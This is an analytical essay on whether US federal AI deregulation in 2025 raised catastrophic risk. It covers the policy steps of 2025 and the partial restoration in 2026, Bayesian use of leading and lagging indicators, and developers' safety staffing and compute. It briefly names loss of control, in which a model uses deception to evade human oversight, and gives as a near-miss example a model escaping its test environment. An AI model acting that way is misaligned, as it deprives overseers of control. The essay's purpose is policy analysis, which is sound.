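# Indicators that could show whether 2025 AI deregulation raised catastrophic risk

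## What was deregulated in 2025 and what was restored in 2026

In 2025 the United States federal government withdrew or weakened much of its policy on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 it restored part of that policy, nearly all of it in voluntary form. The term *2025 deregulation* covers the federal withdrawals in 2025, including federal pressure on states over their own AI laws. President Donald Trump's administration defended the changes as a way to keep American companies ahead of foreign rivals. Critics worry that less federal oversight makes an AI system more likely to cause a disaster or help someone cause one.

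No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compare the number of catastrophes before and after deregulation. The evidence has to come from observable indicators, such as the number of staff that developers assign to safety and who tests models before release.

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Catastrophic risk is the probability that AI causes or enables mass death or comparable damage. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), named the three main routes to such harm. A model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software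 flaws. Or it could use deception to evade human oversight, which is usually called loss of control.

Developers manage these dangers largely through rules they write themselves. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or uncontrolled action of a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Safeguards offer much less protection in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

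Governments also test models. The US does so through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### Timeline

| Date | Step | Legal character |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Ends a binding duty to report and takes away the basis of a planned rule |
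| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Statement of priorities, with a review of earlier agency actions |
| June 3, 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | New emphasis for a voluntary arrangement |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Statement of priorities |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Repeals nothing; puts pressure on binding state laws |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | New voluntary arrangement |
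| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary company pledges |
| October 4, 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Task force with 120 days to report |
| November 3, 2026 | Midterm elections | No change in law so far |

### The binding duty that ended in January 2025

Most of Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, classes the order as applying primarily to government. But Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for the national defense.

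A developer had to report three kinds of information:

- its plans for training the model, and how it protected that training against attack
- who held the model's parameters, and how it guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days.

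Section 4.2 imposed a duty to disclose. The government would learn of a dangerous ability from the developer, in confidence, and could then decide what to do about it. The section set no standard that a model had to meet and gave no official the power to hold back a release.

Commerce first acted on the section on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to the relevant companies. That September, it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have replaced the one-time survey with regular reporting. Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter of any large training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all" models then in use. It estimated the total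 burden at 5,000 hours a year. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not final, based on a copy from November 2024. The order that the rule was based on was revoked two months later.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The order is one of 78 listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its revocation was the only 2025 step that removed a binding federal duty from frontier developers, and that duty was narrow and less than 15 months old. Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could presumably order similar reports without new legislation.

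### The other steps of 2025

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. It also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new aim. The order itself removed no further duties from developers. Its practical effect depended on what the review found and what agencies then chose to drop.

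The renaming of the AI Safety Institute as CAISI is harder to classify. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced it on June 3. Lutnick used the language of deregulation, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quotes his pledge that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had never had the power to impose standards. It tested models by agreement with their developers, and that work continued under the new name. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, described the center that month as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Carvao (2025), in a comment for the Harvard Kennedy School, found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory and concluded that the commitment to standards had survived while the emphasis had moved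 from safety to "secure innovation."

The June 2025 step redirected a voluntary arrangement without removing it, but the new direction could still matter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples cover two of the three routes to catastrophe and omit the third, loss of control, although Lutnick did not rule out other subjects.

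The AI Action Plan followed in July. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that Trump's administration presented it as a strategy for winning a race. In the plan's introduction, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, three senior officials say it sets out policy recommendations for the administration to carry out. Such a document does not remove any duties, but it can change what agencies, and perhaps companies, expect to happen next.

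In December, Trump issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. It also called for draft legislation to displace conflicting state laws. Like the January revocation, it targeted binding duties, but an executive order cannot repeal state law by itself, so those duties stayed in force unless a court, Congress or the state itself removed them.

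Together, the 2025 steps ended one federal reporting duty and the plan to make it permanent. Federal model testing and the state laws stayed in place, and developers could still keep their own capability thresholds and publish system cards. Any large effect on risk would therefore probably have been indirect. For example, developers might have relaxed their safety practices because they no longer expected regulation, or states might have held back for fear of a lawsuit. Such effects are possible, but they are much harder to observe than a repealed rule.

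### The partial return in 2026

On May 5, 2026, the administration announced that CAISI had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. The White House postponed an executive order on the same subject at short notice that month, and Trump signed an almost identical text on June 2, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). EY attributes the delay to worries among White House officials and in industry about the effect on innovation.

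The June order, number 14409, is published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmark. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on the framework includes a statement that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

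The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was not unusually good at hacking would not reach the threshold. Outsiders also had little means of judging how the framework operated, because the administration had not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking for its release in September, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

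Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. She attributed the shelved draft partly to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had described as too dangerous for public release. If she is right, an advance in capability helped cause the policy change, which will make the effects of the two harder to separate.

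The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page signed by Trump and executives of six technology companies, came on September 29. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out its four commitments. Each company will keep internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep the models out of systems they should not access. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent external auditor will assess them, and a committee of the board will oversee both. The Accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats and touches on loss of control. It is weaker in one respect, because the companies choose how to police themselves and the government's part is small, so it counts as a restoration only in a loose sense.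 Crowell & Moring read it as a step away from the scrutiny that the June order had promised.

Crowell & Moring point to a precedent for it in 2023, when Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies. Cameron's description of Biden's whole approach as voluntary fits those pledges but omits the reports that section 4.2 made compulsory, which the 2026 measures have not restored.

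Mandatory requirements for AI developers may yet return. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that on October 4 Trump announced the group, which is to coordinate federal AI policy. (A separate order of September 29 had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence.") Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due at the beginning of February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement. According to the Hindustan Times, which draws on media accounts of the group's charter, the group is to study whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, as well as the harm that excessive regulation might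 do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models, to expand incident reporting and override only state laws less strict than the bill. It had not become law at the start of December, and the new majorities do not take their seats until January.

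### The question

Whether deregulation raised catastrophic risk is easily confused with whether that risk rose after January 2025 and whether safety practice weakened. The risk may well have risen simply because models became more capable, which could have happened under any federal policy. Weaker safety practice, such as developers testing or publishing less, can be checked fairly directly. But a developer may cut its testing because a competitor is about to release a model, regardless of federal policy, and not every lapse makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely.

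The question here is narrower. Did the 2025 steps make a catastrophe over some period, say the next ten years, more likely than it would have been if the government had kept its policy of early January 2025? Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 in 2024 and 3 in 1,000 in 2026. If it would also have reached 3 in 1,000 under the old policy, the deregulation contributed nothing to the increase. If it would have reached only 2 in 1,000, the deregulation accounts for half of the increase.

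Nobody can observe P0, and it is unclear what scenario it should describe. Keeping the old policy might have led to a final reporting rule in 2025, or to a draft that was never finalized. The partial restoration of policy in 2026 also complicates P1, because a catastrophe in 2028 would happen under whatever rules are in force by then. The 2025 steps could still have contributed to it through something that later policy cannot undo, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model before the rules changed again.

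P1 could also be lower than P0 if lighter rules helped American companies stay ahead of less careful foreign rivals. Trump's December order describes these companies as being in a race with adversaries.

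## What an indicator can and cannot show about a rare catastrophe

Almost two years have passed since January 2025 without an AI catastrophe. This is very weak evidence about whether deregulation raised the risk, because a catastrophe was unlikely in so short a time either way.

### Two quiet years

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the annual probability of a catastrophe would have been 0.1% under the old policy and that deregulation doubled it to 0.2%. Without the doubling, the probability of two years with no catastrophe is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. With the doubling, it is 0.998 × 0.998, or about 0.996. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no change equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 49.95% after two years without a catastrophe. It would take about 400 such years to lower it to 40%.

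Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against very large increases in risk. If deregulation had raised the annual risk to 20%, the probability of two years without a catastrophe would be only 0.64, and the same observer should lower the probability they assign to that increase from 50% to 39%. The record since January 2025 is therefore some evidence against the most extreme claims, but almost none against modest ones.

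Even a catastrophe would be only limited evidence that deregulation had raised the risk. With the figures above, a catastrophe would be about twice as likely if the risk had doubled, so seeing one would raise the observer's probability of a doubling from 50% to 67%. Investigators would probably learn more from how it happened, for example whether the reports that Biden's order required would have revealed the danger in time.

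### Injury counts and failing precautions

Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened, and leading indicators measure the precautions taken before it. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011), a briefing note for safety managers, describes leading indicators as signs of whether an organization's risk controls are adequate before there is a problem. Lagging indicators show how those controls performed once a problem occurred.

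The chemical industry learned how much the choice of indicator matters after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on March 23, 2005. BP then formed an independent panel, known as the Baker Panel, to examine its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that the company had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Because injury rates had been improving, BP wrongly concluded that process safety was acceptable. The panel also warned that time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well" and can breed complacency.

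The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, similarly found serious deficiencies in the refinery's safety management while most attention was on the injury rate, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007).

Injury rates misled BP because most refinery injuries have little to do with explosions. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that they come mostly from hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents. A company can reduce these while its pressure valves and alarms deteriorate. He notes that nobody would judge an airline's safety in the air by how often its employees miss work through injury. Similarly, everyday AI harms such as fraud might fall while developers neglect the safeguards meant to keep their models from helping someone build a biological weapon.

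Hopkins disagrees with the Baker Panel, which partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators. He thinks injury rates measured the wrong hazard, and that a lagging indicator of the right hazard would have worked well. The panel itself recommended one, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries. Texas City had several hundred leaks in a single year, enough to calculate a rate and see whether it was rising.

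For Hopkins, the events must be frequent enough to count. If years can pass without one, there is no meaningful annual rate, and a single occurrence does not show that safety is deteriorating. Analysts can sometimes solve this by counting across a whole industry, since deaths that are too rare to count at one refinery may be common enough across all of them. This does not work for AI catastrophes, because none has happened anywhere in the world. Analysts can instead count more frequent events that could lead to a catastrophe, or measure the precautions directly.

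After the disaster, the industry agreed on standard measures. Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, traces them to a March 2007 recommendation by the Chemical Safety Board. The resulting standard, the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (third edition, 2021), divides indicators into four tiers. Keim's pyramid has the most serious leaks at the top and operating discipline at the bottom. *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from CCPS, an engineering association's center for process safety, uses the same tiers and places near misses in the third.

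| Tier | What a refinery measures | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with greater consequences | An AI-assisted attack that does serious damage |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | An AI-assisted attack that does minor damage |
| 3 | Near misses | A model that gets out of its test environment but does no damage |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | The share of planned safety tests that a developer completes before release |

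The top tiers are lagging indicators and the bottom tiers are mostly leading ones, although CCPS draws no firm line between the two in the lower tiers. API considers tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at each facility, so the public mainly sees the harm and knows less than the company about its precautions. Outsiders trying to judge an AI developer face much the same difficulty.

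IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that leading indicators do not predict the future either. They can also measure activity instead of safety. Hopkins gives the example of a plant that carries out every equipment test on schedule and finds that much of the equipment fails. The share of tests done on time would look excellent, so he recommends also tracking the share that failed. For AI, the number of models that outsiders tested before release measures activity, while what the testers found and whether the developer fixed it come closer to measuring safety.

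### How far one indicator should change an opinion

Most indicators of AI risk are ambiguous, so it helps to put a number on how much they count. Bayes' rule does this, and its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The hypothesis is that the 2025 deregulation raised catastrophic risk. Its odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of the same observation if the hypothesis is false.

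For example, suppose that developers had a 60% probability of cutting their safety staff if deregulation raised the risk and a 40% probability if it did not. The likelihood ratio of a cut is then 60/40, or 1.5. Someone who began with even odds that deregulation raised the risk should move to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%, after seeing a cut. Someone who began at 20% should move only to about 27%.

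If no cut happens, the same figures give a likelihood ratio of 40/60, or about 0.67, and the person who began at 50% should move down to 40%. Anyone who uses the indicator as evidence, and so would raise the probability after a cut, must also lower it when there is none.

The 60% and the 40% are the weak point because they rest on judgment, as does every likelihood ratio here. Refinery engineers can check whether plants with more leaks later have more explosions, but there are no AI catastrophes to compare with the indicators. Writing out the arithmetic makes the judgment explicit, so two people who disagree can at least find out whether they disagree about the prior odds or about the indicator.

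### Why six indicators may count as one

We can extend this approach to six indicators: safety staffing, outside testing, the delay before safeguards, incidents, the survival of state laws and the US–China capability gap. Suppose all six point towards higher risk, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 1.5^6, or about 11.4. Even odds then become 11.4 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

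Indicators are independent here if an observer who already knew whether deregulation had raised the risk could not predict the others any better by learning the value of one. This must hold both if deregulation raised the risk and if it did not.

At the other extreme, all six indicators might have one common cause. Suppose a race to release new models made developers cut safety staff, shorten outside testing and delay safeguards, and also moved the other three indicators. Once the first indicator had moved, the other five would move too, whether or not deregulation had raised the risk. Each of those five would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio would stay at 1.5 and the probability at about 60%.

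The true probability is probably somewhere in between. If the six indicators provided as much evidence as two independent ones, it would be 69%, and if they provided as much as three, it would be 77%. Staffing, outside testing and the delay before safeguards all depend on decisions by the same few companies, so 92% is almost certainly too high even if every indicator points the same way. A seventh indicator from those companies might add very little evidence, and a weaker one from a different source could add more.

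### Five tests for a good indicator

An indicator should help distinguish between the hypotheses that deregulation did and did not raise catastrophic risk. An alarming observation cannot do this if it was just as likely without deregulation. For example, if developers had been 90% likely to shorten their safety tests under either policy, shorter tests would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not support either hypothesis.

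People should also agree in advance whether a rise or a fall in each indicator would count as bad news. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is doing more harm or that companies have become more willing to report it. A developer that hires more safety staff may be taking greater care, or it may have found more to worry about. Anyone who chooses between these readings after seeing the figures can make almost any result fit what they already believed.

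The indicator needs a baseline from before 2025, measured in the same way as later figures, because a change in definition can create a false trend. In 2021, CCPS moved leaks of corrosive chemicals into less serious categories and dropped some of them from the top two tiers. It acknowledged that this might reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of chemicals released.

Someone outside the company should be able to check an indicator. CCPS lists "auditable" as a quality of a good indicator, and BP's experience shows why. The Baker Panel found that BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses. BP also combined figures from different refineries as they moved up the hierarchy, so reports to senior managers no longer showed how each site was performing.

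Finally, an indicator should resist gaming, so that a company finds it hard to improve the figure without improving safety. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A measure may track safety fairly well while nobody has much reason to manipulate it, but once a bonus, a fine or a reputation depends on it, people look for the easiest way to improve it. For instance, Hopkins notes that the Baker Panel recommended including safety indicators in performance pay. That could make managers take leaks more seriously, but it could also make them slower to report a leak.

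California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, could create a similar incentive. Developers must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines give developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them.

Few indicators will do well on all five tests. Published figures are the easiest to check, but companies also have the most reason to make them look good. Internal records of failed tests may be more revealing, but outsiders rarely see them.

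### What existing indices measure

Several organizations already publish AI governance scores. Some score countries, usually on their laws, policies and institutions. The main criticism of these indices is that they count laws and documents and do not measure reductions in risk.

One such index, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), covers governance frameworks, government initiatives, the work of civil society and background conditions. Its methodology does not assess whether the measures achieve their aims or what effects AI has in practice. According to its main report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the index also considers whether a framework is enforceable and whether a government is carrying it out. This distinguishes a law in force from a statement of intentions, but it cannot show that either one made a catastrophe less likely.

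The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is more directly about catastrophic risk. It uses public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI, with 22 indicators in six areas. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and countries without such arrangements will produce poor incident counts. But the assessment describes the situation at the end of August 2026 and gives no comparable figure from before 2025.

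Documents can be especially misleading as a measure of deregulation. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 documents from the AGORA database. Each document received a score from 1 to 3 for how extensively it discussed each of 24 types of risk, and good coverage required clear references and at least several sentences of description. This is a sensible way to find topics that policymakers have neglected, but it measures the amount of text, so a long voluntary plan could score higher than a short binding rule. A plain count of federal AI documents would be worse, because Trump's 2025 orders would all have raised it, including the ones that withdrew or attacked existing policy.

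Other indices score companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

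These low scores may not mean that the companies' safety practices are poor. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and they note that a company may do more than it publishes or fail to do what it has promised. They also checked whether a framework includes a process, but not how good the process is. A developer could score well for having a capability threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model.

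A company's score can depend considerably on which material is assessed. SaferAI's 12-company assessment gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also rated Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI has no comparable baseline from before 2025 because its 2024 ratings covered all public documents, including system cards and research papers, while its later ratings covered only the frameworks.

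Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, raises the more basic objection that the frameworks themselves may not measure catastrophic risk properly. She treats a framework as a measuring instrument. Developers cannot observe the risk directly, so they infer it from evidence such as a model's performance on dangerous tasks and red-team results, then assign the model a safety level. The measurement is valid if the level reflects the actual risk and reliable if different evaluators would assign the same level.

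Her main example is the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. That version defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model. Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out harm from several models working together, each of which might pass its own tests, and harm that AI causes indirectly, for example by contributing to an arms race. She also finds no rigorous justification for the thresholds of deaths and damage that count as catastrophic. Passing a red-team test also gives limited reassurance, because testers may be less inventive than real attackers and cannot try every possible input.

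These are serious problems for estimating how large the risk is. They matter somewhat less for judging whether it rose, because a flawed indicator can still detect a change if its flaws stay the same. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows a gain in weight.

Unfortunately, developers keep changing the standards they are measured against. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification when they revised their frameworks. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published the final version the following month without those thresholds.

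## Safety staffing and budgets at developers

After January 2025, developers may have spent a smaller share of their resources on safety because they expected less regulation. A company that must report its red-team results to the government has a reason to hire people who can run good tests. If the requirement is removed, that reason disappears, although the company may have others, such as protecting its reputation or avoiding lawsuits. Safety budgets could still have grown, but more slowly than they would have under the old policy.

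Public figures on developers' safety staffing and budgets are too sparse to show whether either changed after the 2025 deregulation. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and cover a single week in July 2026.

### Four measures of effort

Safety headcount is the number of people who work mainly on safety. Dividing it by the number of all researchers and engineers gives safety's share of technical staff. Safety's share of compute is the fraction of a developer's computing power that goes to safety work. Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so even a big team can do little without it. Authority to delay a release covers who can hold a model back on safety grounds and who can overrule them.

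A developer's safety headcount can rise while safety's share of its technical staff falls. For example, a developer might have 100 safety staff among 1,000 technical staff, and two years later have 150 among 3,000. It could truthfully announce its largest safety team ever, because headcount has risen by half, but safety's share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

Whether the number of safety staff or their share of technical staff better reflects the actual risk depends on the work they do. Suppose a company's technical staff grows from 1,000 to 3,000, and the safety staff within that total grows from 100 to 150. Testing one model for the ability to help build a pathogen takes about the same effort at either size, so the larger safety team could probably test it more thoroughly. But if safety staff also review what everyone else builds, each would have 19 technical colleagues to keep up with instead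 of 9. The share is the better guide to a company's priorities, which is what the hypothesis is about.

Safety headcount and budget don't show how much influence safety staff have over a developer's decisions. A team of 150 that can only give advice may prevent less harm than a team of 20 that can stop a release.

### Anthropic's compute figures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three metrics that developers could publish, including how they allocate compute. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported the results for Anthropic itself. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week, and about 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI. The week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building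 AI surging?*

Several news reports misreported these figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Scripps News both wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The two percentages are shares of different totals, not the ends of a range, and both exclude the computing power that serves customers. "Monitoring" is also too narrow, since Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations as examples of safety work.

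The 6% share may understate Anthropic's safety work. When computing power advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called the figures conservative. Infobae also reports the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A developer could therefore employ many safety researchers and still devote a small share of its compute to them.

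One week may also be unrepresentative. If a large training run doubled the compute used for research while safety work stayed the same, safety's share would drop from 6% to 3%.

The bigger problem is that there is no 2024 figure to compare with the 6%, which is about equally likely whether or not the 2025 deregulation raised catastrophic risk. Anthropic plans to publish its metrics regularly, so they may eventually show a trend, but only from July 2026 onward.

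OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable shares. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other developers could make the same measurements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does compare companies, but an index is a poor substitute for a common accounting rule. The *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited each company to "showcase additional information" about how it manages risk, which lets companies choose what to include.

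It is also unclear how much a larger share for safety would reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, the developer moves extra compute from customers to safety research and uses most of it early. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk is assumed to be lower to begin with.

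These effects are large, but they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing that taking compute from capability research also delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. Safety's share of research compute would rise in both cases, so an observer could not tell from the share alone which had happened.

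### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires it to file a prospectus, the S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A safety budget published there would be more credible than one in a blog post because companies can be liable for misleading investors.

Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, and it described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' review of the draft. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. This is the trade-off behind the hypothesis, but Anthropic did not quantify it in the draft.

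Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26. It reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That is about 3.8 times as much. If safety's share of this spending had halved over the year, safety spending would still have nearly doubled. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a statement that safety spending has grown at a company growing this fast.

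In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right about the tone, but a company has reason to sound like a normal business to investors and careful to regulators, so the tone is weak evidence of what it does.

### Who can delay a release

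There is more public information about authority than about budgets, at least for Anthropic. In February 2026, the company replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a new version. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the new version gives senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto big advances in capability, and that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time.

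The earlier version committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the new version abandoned this commitment. In the exchange that followed, which Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. The October S-1 also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company evidently still delays models sometimes, but it is no longer committed to doing so.

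Anthropic dropped the promise after the federal retreat, as the hypothesis predicts, but competition could explain the change equally well. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. A company with that view might have dropped the promise even under Biden's reporting duty, which did not restrain its competitors either. I would be more persuaded if several developers with different competitive positions made the same change.

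Formal authority can also be hard to trace. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body that has no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with the support of employees, and that the trustees look better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. An organization chart does not show whether the holder of a veto understands the danger or can easily be replaced, and the value of the veto depends on both.

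### OpenAI's 20% pledge

An earlier promise by OpenAI shows why a published percentage needs to be checkable. In July 2023, the company said that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up the Superalignment team to do this.

The pledge was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team would receive in any given year. It did not publish how much the team had received, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was on schedule.

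OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. Biden's executive order was still in force, so the 2025 deregulation cannot have caused the apparent compute shortfall or the team's closure. Because developers also broke safety promises before January 2025, promises broken since then do not by themselves show that deregulation was the cause.

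### Resignations and closed teams

Departures are easier to observe than budgets because people who leave often explain why. Ghaffary reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Others resigned publicly from AI companies in February and October.

A resignation like this could mean that a company's safety practices have weakened, that the practices are unchanged but the models have become more dangerous, or that employees have become more willing to say in public what they previously said in private. Only the first explanation would directly support the hypothesis about staffing and budgets.

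The details of staff departures can help show whether safety practices weakened, models became more dangerous, or employees became more willing to speak publicly. If practices had weakened, I would expect employees to name a canceled test or an objection that managers had overruled, and departures to be concentrated at the companies that had cut back. If the models had simply become more dangerous, people would probably also leave companies whose practices had not changed. If employees had only become more willing to speak, public letters would increase while total departures stayed about the same.

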